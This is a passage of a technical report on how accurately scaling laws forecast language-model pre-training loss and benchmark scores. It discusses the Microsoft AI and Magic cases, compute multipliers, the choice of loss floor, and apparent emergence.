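*MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's June 2026 report, includes a case in which the data mixture made a forecast inaccurate. It describes a "scaling ladder", a series of models of increasing size that share one design. They are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. The models range from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters, and within each experiment they all get the same number of tokens per active parameter. The team fits the basic law to the results and uses it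 to judge proposed changes to the architecture or data.

Microsoft AI had used two optimization methods to design two mixtures of training text for an earlier generation of models. One was about half code, and the other contained much more science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The small runs suggested that the STEM-heavy mixture would give a lower loss on held-out STEM text. Microsoft AI then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens, keeping everything else the same. By the usual formula, each run took about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

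The STEM-heavy model had the lower loss on STEM text early on, so the forecast would have looked right a third of the way through training. The two curves crossed about halfway through, and the code-heavy model finished with the lower loss.

The team traced the reversal to two sources with high-quality STEM content but many near-duplicates. These sources made up 11.8% of the STEM-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other mixture. The team hypothesizes that the sources helped small models a lot, but the larger model ran out of new things to learn from them. This fits the timing of the crossover, but the team doesn't report rerunning the large model without the two sources, so the explanation is only plausible.

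The OpenEuroLLM and particle-physics tests were unlikely to reveal this kind of failure. In both, the researchers held one dataset fixed and predicted how low the loss would go. Microsoft AI tried to predict which of two datasets would do better, which depends on the small difference between two curves. Even if both forecasts are accurate to within 1%, they can put the datasets in the wrong order. The reversal also occurred in one category of text. A forecast of average loss can look accurate even when the forecasts for mathematics and code are wrong in opposite directions.

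Microsoft AI has since changed its procedure. When it tests data on the ladder, it shrinks the individual sources so that a small model repeats them as often as the final model will. It also checks whether the ranking of mixtures changes with scale. The best mixture from the main search was still the best in a later check with 2.8 times as much compute. That is encouraging, but it is a much smaller increase in scale than the step to the final model, which had 34.7 billion active parameters and took about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP for 30 trillion tokens. The company published that run's training-loss curve without a forecast, so the run is not in the table of cases.

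### How large a miss is normal

The published cases support a band of about 1% either side of the forecast when the small and large runs use the same recipe, the developer has tuned the small runs thoroughly, and the formula has already passed a held-out test. For language models, the evidence covers extrapolations of less than tenfold. The evidence from particle-physics models extends to about a hundredfold, but applying it to language models assumes that the result carries over to text.

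The error band widens to 2 or 3% in less favourable conditions. On the Farseer runs furthest from their fit, Videau and colleagues' forecasts missed by an average in that range with either formula. The two fits to the original Chinchilla data differ by 2.8% at the Chinchilla model's compute. No public case gives a measured percentage for extrapolations beyond a hundredfold, so any band at that distance is a guess.

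A forecast's accuracy depends as much on how thoroughly the small runs were tuned as on how far it extrapolates. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. With only four combinations of settings tried at each size, no law appeared. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. This result is more hopeful than the literature's general suspicion of small models, but few developers try that many combinations.

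In the same experiments, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut the squared error on the test by 98%. Ajroldi and colleagues also confirmed Porian and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more from this decay, so a forecast from small runs without it could miss by much more than 1%. Forecasters still have a strong reason to leave it out, because Ajroldi and colleagues spent about 79% of their compute on it.

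A loss 0.5% below the forecast is ordinary. A loss 3% below it is worth explaining if the developer's earlier forecasts were within 1%, but could be ordinary if the developer has no track record or used the Chinchilla formula far outside its fitted range. Whether a gap between 1% and 3% is ordinary depends on the details of the fit.

Under the invented law, even a 1% forecasting error would equal nearly a fifth of the excess loss remaining at 10^27 FLOP, so an ordinary error can look like a substantial improvement in the recipe.

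### How far to trust the published record

Developers have more reason to publish a forecast that came true than one that failed, which could make the typical error look much smaller than it is. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, and developers publish only the forecasts that landed within 1%. They would publish 38% of their forecasts, and the average miss among those would be about 0.5%, compared with 1.6% across all forecasts. Nobody knows how strong the selection is. Microsoft AI did publish its reversed ranking, but presented it as a lesson learned on the way to a successful model.

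A run that collapses has no final loss to compare with its forecast, so statistics on forecast accuracy leave it out. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a small company that trains coding models, mentions that the company's first attempts to scale up "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways".

Magic's charts plot four runs of the latest recipe, the largest with 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP, and a smooth curve that could easily be mistaken for a forecast. The company seems to have fitted the curve to all four runs. If so, the largest run's closeness to the curve doesn't show that its loss could have been predicted.

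The printed losses allow a rough test. If we assume the smallest run used 10^21 FLOP and fit the basic law to the three smaller runs, the forecast for the largest run is 0.189 bits per byte on private code. The measured loss was 0.194, about 3% higher. On research papers, the same calculation gives 0.368 against a measured 0.383, about 4% higher. These results are fragile, because three runs exactly determine the law's three parameters and leave no data to check the fit. Rounding in the printed losses could also shift the gaps by two or three percentage points. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a smooth curve through a company's own runs as evidence that its forecasts are accurate to within 1%.

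A held-out test can also lose some of its value if researchers use it to choose between formulas. Ajroldi and colleagues tried the Chinchilla formula, considered adding a term to it, and chose the formula from *Skaling* instead, partly for its accuracy on the held-out model. If they had tried twenty formulas, one might have done well by luck. This is a minor worry here, because the formula they chose also fitted the smaller runs much better and came from earlier work on other data. But a developer forecasting a run that hasn't been trained yet has to choose a formula without seeing the result. The gap between 0.25% and 0.8% is a fair measure of how much the choice of formula mattered in this test.

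Registering a forecast before the run removes most of these problems, because the developer can't quietly drop a failure or change the formula afterwards. Marin did this for its 10^23 FLOP run. The physicists trained their five large models after making the fit, which guards against fitting the law to those models' results. But they published the forecasts and results together, so readers have to trust that no other forecasts went unreported, as they do with OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. One registered run can't show how large an error is normal. That would take a series of registered runs from the same developer, including any that missed their forecasts.

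The open tests also used far less compute than the largest runs. By Magic's count, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model with public weights, took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train. That is about 100 times as much as Marin's registered run and over 3,000 times as much as the largest held-out run at OpenEuroLLM. Applying the 1% band to a frontier model means assuming that forecasts stay as accurate across that gap, and the ranking of Microsoft AI's two mixtures reversed within it.

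## Converting a gap in loss into an amount of compute

The compute multiplier expresses a gap in loss in terms of compute. It is how many times as much compute the old recipe would need to match the new run's loss.

### The formula

Suppose a developer fits the basic law to the old recipe and uses it to forecast the loss for a budget C:

L_forecast = E + A·C^(−γ)

The run then reaches a lower loss. The old recipe could have reached it too, with a budget M times as large:

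L_observed = E + A·(M·C)^(−γ)

Subtracting E from both sides of each equation and dividing the first by the second cancels A and C, which leaves

M = ((L_forecast − E)/(L_observed − E))^(1/γ)

M depends on the two excess losses and the exponent, so someone who has both losses and trusts E and γ can calculate it without knowing the run's compute.

The formula uses the same floor for both recipes. That is reasonable if both models predict the same text, because the floor is supposed to be a property of the text. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) makes this argument when it compares two designs for models that handle both images and text.

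The multiplier also depends on scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) fits separate scaling laws to a standard model and a model that gains layers during training. The growing model's multiplier was 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the paper projects 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP.

### A run of 10^27 FLOP

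In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla formula, γ is 0.178, so M is the ratio of the excess losses, raised to the power 5.6. For a budget of 10^27 FLOP, the compute-optimal model has about 3.3 trillion parameters and trains on 50 trillion tokens. The size penalty is 0.021 nats and the data penalty is 0.020. The forecast loss is 1.859, of which only 0.042 is excess.

If the run finishes 0.3% below the forecast, at 1.853, the excess falls from 0.042 to 0.036, a ratio of 1.155, and M is about 2.2. If it finishes 1% below, at 1.840, the excess falls to 0.023 and M is about 28. At 2% below, M is about 290,000, but a wrong floor is a much more likely explanation for that result than a recipe that is 290,000 times as efficient. At 2.3% below, the loss is under the floor and the formula gives no value for M.

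The same percentage is worth much less in a smaller run, because more of the loss is excess. These figures all come from the refit:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Forecast loss | Excess loss | Multiplier for a loss 1% below forecast | Drop in loss from doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.306 | 0.488 | 1.3 | 2.5% |
| 5.76 × 10^23 | 1.974 | 0.157 | 2.1 | 0.93% |
| 10^27 | 1.859 | 0.042 | 28 | 0.26% |

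This is why a published improvement can have a big drop in loss but only a modest compute multiplier. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), which changes how information passes between a model's layers, reports a loss 2.7% below the standard design at its largest size. The average multiplier over its four sizes is only 1.58, assuming a loss floor of 0.72. Under the refit, a 2.7% gap would be impossible at 10^27 FLOP.

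The last column of the table shows why it is hard to detect a better recipe from one very large run. Published results support a normal forecast error of about 1%, and only in favourable conditions. At 10^27 FLOP, a loss 1% below the forecast looks like 28 times the compute, and a loss 1% above it looks like an eighth. A recipe that was twice as efficient would lower the loss by 0.26%, well within the forecast error. The developer would have a much better chance of seeing the improvement by training both recipes at 10^21 FLOP and comparing them directly.

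Random variation between runs is a smaller problem. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) repeated training runs with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and data order. For the paper's method, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0019 nats at 217 million parameters and 0.0004 at 608 million. A difference of 0.0004 nats would change the multiplier in the 10^27 example by about 6%.

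### Why the assumed floor decides the answer

The refit's floor is uncertain, and other defensible fits give very different multipliers for the same percentage gaps:

| Law | Forecast excess at 10^27 FLOP | Loss 0.3% below forecast | Loss 1% below forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted Chinchilla | 0.042 | 2.2 | 28 |
| Original Chinchilla, unrounded | 0.071 | 1.7 | 6 |
| No floor, exponent 0.05 | The whole loss | 1.06 | 1.2 |

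With no floor and an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute would lower a loss of 1.859 by about 0.20 nats, compared with 0.014 under the refit. A gap of 1%, or 0.019 nats, is therefore less than a tenth of the reduction from a tenfold increase in compute under the law with no floor, but more than the full reduction under the refit. The refit's larger exponent lowers the compute multiplier that corresponds to the gap, but its loss above the floor is about 45 times smaller, which raises the multiplier by more.

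The exponent and the floor have to come from the same fit. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 when they leave out the floor. In one of its examples, adding a floor raises the exponent from 0.067 to 0.120. Combining an exponent of 0.05 with the refit's floor would give a multiplier of about 140,000 for the 1% gap.

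Adding the floor in that case also improved the fit, from 96% of the variation explained to 99.99%. The better fit is a good reason to distrust a law without a floor, and therefore the reassuring 1.2, but it doesn't show which floor to use.

Karypis and colleagues show how little small runs can contribute to that choice. They compared a standard method of encoding the positions of tokens with a version that learns some of the settings. The new method had the lower loss at all five model sizes, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. When they fitted the basic law to the standard method, every floor between 0.3 and 1.0 nats matched the five losses to within a typical error of 0.006 nats. For the largest model, these were the multipliers:

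| Assumed floor (nats) | Multiplier at 2.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.982 |
| 0.5 | 1.008 |
| 0.641 (best fit) | 1.031 |
| 0.8 | 1.063 |
| 1.0 | 1.118 |

A multiplier of 0.982 would mean that the new method uses compute less efficiently than the standard one, which is impossible when its loss is lower. This can happen because the fitted curve doesn't pass exactly through the standard method's results, and for an improvement this small the misfit can be larger than the gap. Adding the new method's runs and fitting a shared floor didn't narrow the range, because the two curves are nearly parallel. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), which uses the same formula to express the harm from repeated text as lost compute, has a similar weakness because six runs are barely enough to determine the law's three numbers.

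Karypis and colleagues avoided the need for a floor by drawing straight lines between the standard method's measured losses, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and reading the multiplier from those lines. They got 1.034 for the largest model. This works well only where the standard method has runs with losses both above and below the one being compared, and their largest model already required a small extrapolation. A laboratory is unlikely to train with the standard method at 10^27 FLOP just to have a comparison, so for a run of that size it is more honest to report the gap in nats, with a range of multipliers for the floors that fit the data.

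### Several meanings of "twice as good as predicted"

A rumour that a model came out "twice as good as predicted" could mean any of these, again using the refit at 10^27 FLOP:

| Meaning | Loss | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 1.859 | 1 |
| Twice the compute efficiency | 1.854, or 0.26% lower | 2 |
| Half the excess loss | 1.838, or 1.1% lower | 49 |
| Twice the expected improvement over a 10^26 FLOP model | 1.838, or 1.1% lower | 53 |
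| Twice the forecast test score | Unknown | Unknown |

Half the total loss is not in the table because 0.93 is far below the floor.

Halving the excess loss corresponds to a compute multiplier of 2^(1/γ), a formula given by Zhao and Ren, regardless of the size of the run. A model described in a headline as twice as good as expected could have either twice the compute efficiency or half the excess loss. Doubling compute efficiency is a good year's work for a research team, or less, while halving the excess loss, with a multiplier of 49 in one step, would be astonishing.

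Converting a doubled test score into an amount of compute requires a second curve that relates loss to the score. Going from 5% to 10% on a hard test may take little extra compute, and a model forecast to score 60% cannot double its score.

### Magic's fiftyfold claim

In its September 2026 research update, Magic said its recipe matches DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. The comparison uses the models before post-training. Magic measured the loss of several open models, in bits per byte, on text it had kept out of its own training data. It then used its fitted curve to find how much compute its recipe needs to match each model's loss.

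DeepSeek's training compute comes from the rule 6 × parameters × tokens. The model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, and it trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. With the 49 billion figure, the rule gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. On private code, Magic's curve reaches DeepSeek's loss of 0.202 at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which gives a multiplier of 48.

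The floor hardly affects the multiplier of 48, because Magic has runs on both sides of DeepSeek's loss. Its largest run used a sixth of DeepSeek's compute and had a loss 4% lower on code, 5% lower on research papers and 13% lower on mathematics. A run with about a tenth of that compute had a loss of 0.202 on code, the same as DeepSeek's. The slopes between Magic's runs imply that a 1% error in DeepSeek's measured loss would change the multiplier by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, so measurement error alone can't explain a multiplier of 48.

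Magic also says that a model as good as its largest one would cost over $100 million to train with DeepSeek's recipe. This claim is less certain because it requires either knowing DeepSeek's scaling curve at losses that V4 Pro did not reach or assuming that the multiplier stays the same there.

The bigger difficulty is what the multiplier measures. It changes a great deal with the text and the rival:

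| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

Kimi K2 is from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Nemotron 3 Ultra is from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Nemotron and DeepSeek are nearly equal on code, but on the worked solutions Magic's advantage over DeepSeek is eight times its advantage over Nemotron. Magic's model and all the compute counts are the same in both rows, so the difference must come from how well each rival's training prepared it for that kind of text.

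The multiplier of 127 calls for particular caution because Magic had Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, write the solutions and kept those with correct answers. A model trained on similar machine-written reasoning would predict such text easily, whether or not it was better at mathematics. On mathematics papers, the multiplier against DeepSeek is only 21.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, consider it obvious that loss on one fixed text can't fairly compare models trained on different data. They used benchmark scores instead and accepted noisier results. The objection is serious in Magic's case, because Magic wants to build coding models and chooses its training data accordingly. It should therefore do best on code and computer science, and it says it gives lower priority to subjects such as local news and sport. But its advantage appears on every text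 in the table, so the objection doesn't invalidate the comparison.

The 6ND estimate of compute can also be wrong. N should include only active parameters; counting all of DeepSeek's would multiply its compute by 33. Zhao and Ren write compute as κND, where κ depends on what the researcher counts. A recipe can also do extra work that 6ND misses. For example, a looped transformer runs the same layers several times, so it does more arithmetic per parameter than a standard model. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* includes each method's overhead in its count but leaves out the final layer that produces the token probabilities. Undercounting one side's compute by 15% shifts the multiplier by only about 15%, whereas the formula raises an error in the excess loss to a power of five or six.

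DeepSeek's choice of model size probably matters more. DeepSeek trained its model on over 670 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 20 in the Chinchilla recipe, presumably so that the model would take less compute to run. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal model would reach the same loss with about a third of the training compute. This is only a rough estimate, because the formula describes models that use all their parameters for every token. But if Magic's runs are nearer the optimum, part of the factor of 48 comes from DeepSeek's choice of a smaller model trained on more data.

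The choice of comparison model can matter even more. Chen and colleagues' largest model matched a 2020 GPT-3 model on a set of benchmarks with roughly 20 times less compute, but its multiplier over their own standard model was 1.8. Magic compared itself with open models and cites evidence that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark 3.3 times. Dividing the multiplier of 31 for code by those figures gives about 12 against Kimi K3 and 9 against Muse Spark, if multipliers measured on different text can be combined this way.

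Finally, Magic ran the tests itself, and outsiders can't repeat them because the code and the mathematics problems are private. Magic did remove test documents that shared a 96-character passage with its training data. It also extracted the test text with different software from what it uses for training data, since a model can learn the quirks of extraction software. And it had Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for customers, check the open models' results. The Fireworks check guards against an unfairly weak baseline, but not against an error in Magic's own losses or compute.

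Magic attributes its progress to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. Its multiplier covers all of them together.

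## From loss to test scores: how far capability can be forecast

Most public claims about a surprisingly good model cite test scores, because few outsiders see its loss. Forecasting a score requires a loss forecast and a rule for how the score changes as loss falls. That rule is much less reliable than the scaling law for loss, and post-training can change the score without changing pre-training loss.

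### Two ways to forecast a score

The usual two-step method puts a loss forecast into an S-shaped logistic curve. Developers often use the loss on the correct answers to the test instead of the loss on general text. The curve has this formula:

Accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the difference between b and the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and k sets how steep the rise is.

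This example applies an invented multiple-choice test, with b = 25%, a = 70%, k = 50 and L₀ = 1.84, to the invented loss law from the start of the report.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Forecast loss | Forecast score | Score if loss is 1% higher | Score if loss is 1% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1.90 | 28% | 26% | 33% |
| 10^26 | 1.84 | 60% | 45% | 75% |
| 10^27 | 1.80 | 87% | 78% | 91% |

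A 1% miss in loss is ordinary, but in the middle of this curve it moves the score by 15 points.

The direct method skips loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, fit this formula to scores and compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one. If α is 0.2 and a model trained with 10^21 FLOP has a Q of 20%, the formula gives 8% at 10^20, 36% at 10^22, 53% at 10^23 and 67% at 10^24. The formula therefore also produces an S-shaped curve, with only two fitted numbers. It has no floor like the E in the loss law, because it assumes enough compute would bring a perfect score. That assumption fails for tests with wrong or ambiguous answer keys, and for these the Apple team offers a version with a lower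 ceiling.

### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The formula in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) resembles Apple's, but it averages the logarithms over the problems:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

A problem the model solves half the time adds 0.7 to the sum behind this average, and one it solves once in a thousand tries adds 6.9. A problem it never solves would make the sum infinite. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It recorded its forecasts before training ended but published them only with the results.

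The forecast was very accurate for the group of coding problems that OpenAI chose to show, and OpenAI reported that it was almost as accurate for four of the other five groups. GPT-4 scored below the forecast on the easiest group. The result shows that some coding ability was predictable over a thousandfold increase in compute, but a sudden gain in ability would have been easiest to see on the 15 problems that OpenAI left out.

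Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Meta fitted a straight line relating compute to the loss on the correct answers, using runs of 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. The forecast was slightly too low.

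Meta describes this as extrapolating over four orders of magnitude, and the first step did extrapolate about 3,800-fold. The second step extrapolated much less, because Meta added its older Llama 2 models to the S-shaped curve. The largest of those has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the curve had to extend to only about 45 times that compute. Without such models, Meta would have had to guess the upper part of the curve from its lower part. A laboratory whose new run is far larger than anything it has trained before has to make the same guess for every test that its older models mostly fail.

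### What the newer tests found

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. They fitted a loss law to five small runs and used it to forecast the loss of two models that each took roughly 300 times as much compute as those five together. One had 1.4 billion parameters and was heavily over-trained, meaning that it was trained on far more text than is compute-optimal for its size. It used 900 billion tokens, which is 32 times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. The other had 6.9 billion parameters and a near-optimal ratio. Both forecasts missed by 0.7%. The loss forecasts compared earlier did not include a measured miss for language models over a more than hundredfold increase in compute. This result provides one and supports the 1% band, although both targets were small by current standards.

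To get from loss to scores, the team fitted an exponential curve to the average error rate on 17 tests:

Error = ε − k·e^(−cL)

Here ε, k and c are fitted numbers. This step needed a larger model in the fit, which raised the compute required to about a twentieth of the target's. The table shows how far the forecasts for the 6.9-billion-parameter models missed, as a percentage of the measured error rate.

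| Training text | Average of 17 tests | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The average score was predictable, but most individual test scores weren't. Forecast errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so a model can beat its forecast by a wide margin on one famous test while its overall ability is exactly as expected. Even for the average, an accurate forecast depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. When the team removed a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the forecast error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

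The choice of tests also helped. The team started with 46 and kept the 17 on which a model with 154 million parameters already scored at least 10 points above chance. That is sensible for measuring a trend, but it excludes tests of abilities that only larger models have.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tests and found that scores on only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to read or showed no trend. The 39% could differ with larger models or another definition of irregular. The models were small, so some of the tests without a trend may simply have been too hard for them. The paper also counts a sudden rise as irregular, even though an S-shaped curve could describe it once a few models fall on the rising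 part.

How well test scores can be forecast can depend as much on small details of the test as on the ability it is supposed to measure. Lourie and colleagues compared these results with a second project that used some of the same tests and training text. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean scaling law in the other. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

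The text used to measure loss can also change the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on web text. The order reversed when they measured it on code. OpenAI and Magic both report loss on private code, so their figures may not rank models correctly on other kinds of work.

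Krajewski and colleagues at Apple are more optimistic. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted their direct formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and then forecast the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger on 12 tests. The forecasts missed by 2.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison on the same data, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. The team attributes the two-step method's larger misses to errors in the loss forecast, which grow when the second curve converts loss into a score.

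The average is encouraging, but 6.7-fold is a short extrapolation, and the fit used only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. Measuring error in points also makes misses on low scores look small. On LBPP, a coding test, the forecast missed by 1.5 points, which was 13% of the score. Models trained on C4 alone stayed near chance on code and mathematics, so a law fitted on one mix of data can't be carried over to another.

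The direct method, however accurate, also has a drawback for judging over-performance. If a model beats a direct forecast, the developer can't tell from the forecast whether the loss was lower than expected or the score was higher than expected for that loss. A two-step forecast includes an expected loss, so the developer can check each step separately.

The forecasts get worse as the gap in compute widens. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted how often a 12-billion-parameter model would solve problems, using only models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. When all the models fell below that level, the error grew and the fitted numbers became unreliable.

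Predicting the later part of a single run isn't always easier. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) compares several methods on OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. On ARC-Challenge, a forecast from loss missed by 13 points, while a forecast from another measure of the model's token predictions missed by 2. On ARC-Easy, which has easier questions of the same kind, the forecast from loss missed by 0.1 points and the alternative by 5. A developer who had tested the two methods on only one of these benchmarks would have been wrong about which works better on the other.

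Forecasting a score is harder than comparing two models that have the same loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size, settings or architecture. Its researchers checked this on two versions of the transformer that place the normalization layers differently. On several tests that small models can partly solve, both versions followed the same curve of accuracy against loss. A better architecture should therefore get the same scores that the old one would get if it used more compute to reach the same loss, even if nobody can forecast those scores. If the data changed as well, the two models may have different abilities at the same loss.

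### How a smooth fall in loss can look like a jump

Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model must get all n tokens of an answer right and gives each correct token a probability of e^(−L), its chance of producing the whole answer is e^(−nL). Gadre and colleagues take this example from earlier work and treat it as a special case of their formula. The table shows what the example implies for short and long answers.

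| Loss per answer token (nats) | Score with 1-token answers | Score with 20-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 61% | 0.005% |
| 0.30 | 74% | 0.25% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 1.8% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 37% |

On a test with 100 long answers, the five models would score, in order, 0, 0, perhaps 2, 14 and 37. Someone who saw only these scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly, although the loss on the answers had fallen throughout and the short-answer score had risen steadily. Researchers call such an apparent jump "emergence".

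Long tasks for AI agents have the same problem. A model that completes each step correctly 98% of the time finishes a 100-step task 13% of the time, if it can't recover from mistakes. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.5% it finishes 61%. Real agents recover from some mistakes, which makes the rise less steep, but a modest gain in per-step reliability can still make an agent that usually fails succeed most of the time.

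Multiple-choice tests hide progress in a different way. The model earns a point when it ranks the right answer above all the wrong ones. Its probability for the right answer can grow for a long time without changing the ranking, especially if a tempting wrong answer also becomes more likely. Then the right answer moves into first place on many questions at about the same scale.

Changing the scoring rule can reveal progress that a strict rule hides, or create the appearance of it. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it solves it at least once in 100 attempts 63% of the time. Krajewski and colleagues found that HumanEval scores with repeated attempts were also fairly predictable. A formula fitted to smaller runs and up to 32 attempts missed the held-out results by 2.8 points on average. Comparing a new model's score with many attempts to an old model's score with one provides very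 little information about either model.

The scoring rule doesn't explain every jump in test scores. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that some abilities still appear abruptly under other metrics. It makes sense to check a smoother measure first, such as the probability of the correct answer, and to treat a jump as real if it appears there too. Either kind of jump can happen without a jump in general loss.

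### GPT-4.5 and the reports that scaling had ended

Headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls reports that companies were no longer getting enough in return for bigger pre-training runs. The disappointed reaction to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to confirm those reports. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he thought OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

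OpenAI's own team gave a different account of the pre-training. In a public discussion in spring 2025, quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, one member said two things had defined the GPT models: test loss is predictable, and "lower test loss means greater intelligence". The team measured that loss on OpenAI's internal code, as it had for GPT-4. According to a summary by the software company Weights & Biases, the team trusted loss more than benchmarks, partly because benchmark questions often appear in models' training data.

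This is good evidence of what the team believed, but weaker evidence of how the run performed. OpenAI has published a measured loss for GPT-4.5 but not the forecast, so nobody outside the company can calculate how far the two differed. Raschka reads the published measurements, which also cover later models, as showing that pre-training has not plateaued, but they don't show whether GPT-4.5's loss matched its forecast.

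The reception makes sense even if it did. The team said each whole version number stood for a hundredfold increase, so half a version number would be about a tenfold increase. Under the invented law, that lowers loss by only about 3%. Whether users notice depends on where their tasks lie on the S-shaped curve and on what else they can buy.

By the time GPT-4.5 came out, customers could already buy reasoning models, which post-training teaches to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind these models, developed around September 2024, gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer could match a model with $200 million of pre-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new kind of post-training. On that estimate, OpenAI and its rivals could get roughly the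 benefit of a tenfold larger pre-training run far more cheaply, so GPT-4.5 could have met its loss forecast exactly and still looked like a poor use of money.

OpenAI's next major model supports the same conclusion. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Transformer reports an Epoch AI estimate that it used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. It still became the highest-scoring reasoning model so far on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The late-2024 reports were therefore partly right about where companies would direct new spending, but this doesn't mean the scaling law for loss had failed.

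### Equal loss, different scores

GPT-4o and o3 show the opposite pattern to GPT-4.5. The two OpenAI models had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards the model for successful answers.

The exact scores are uncertain. A table from Epoch AI gives o3 an ECI of 147.06, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, so Lorica's figure may come from another version of the index. A gap of 20 points instead of 22 would make little difference to the argument. Epoch AI puts progress among non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. At that rate a 22-point gain would take nearly four years, but OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart.

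When OpenAI released o3, it said it had increased both the compute for reinforcement learning and the reasoning done at the time of use by another factor of ten. The higher score therefore reflects both what o3 learned from reinforcement learning and how long it can reason about each question, and pre-training loss measures neither.

Pre-training may still matter, since Pachocki argues that the other methods mostly harness the intelligence it produces. If he is right, o3 shows how much ability a model with GPT-4o's loss could support, and a model with lower loss might support more. Comparing the two models can't test this, because they differ only in post-training.

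Ivanov varied both, using 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. The analysis fits a simple equation:

ECI = a − b·(log-perplexity of the pre-trained model) + c·(release date)

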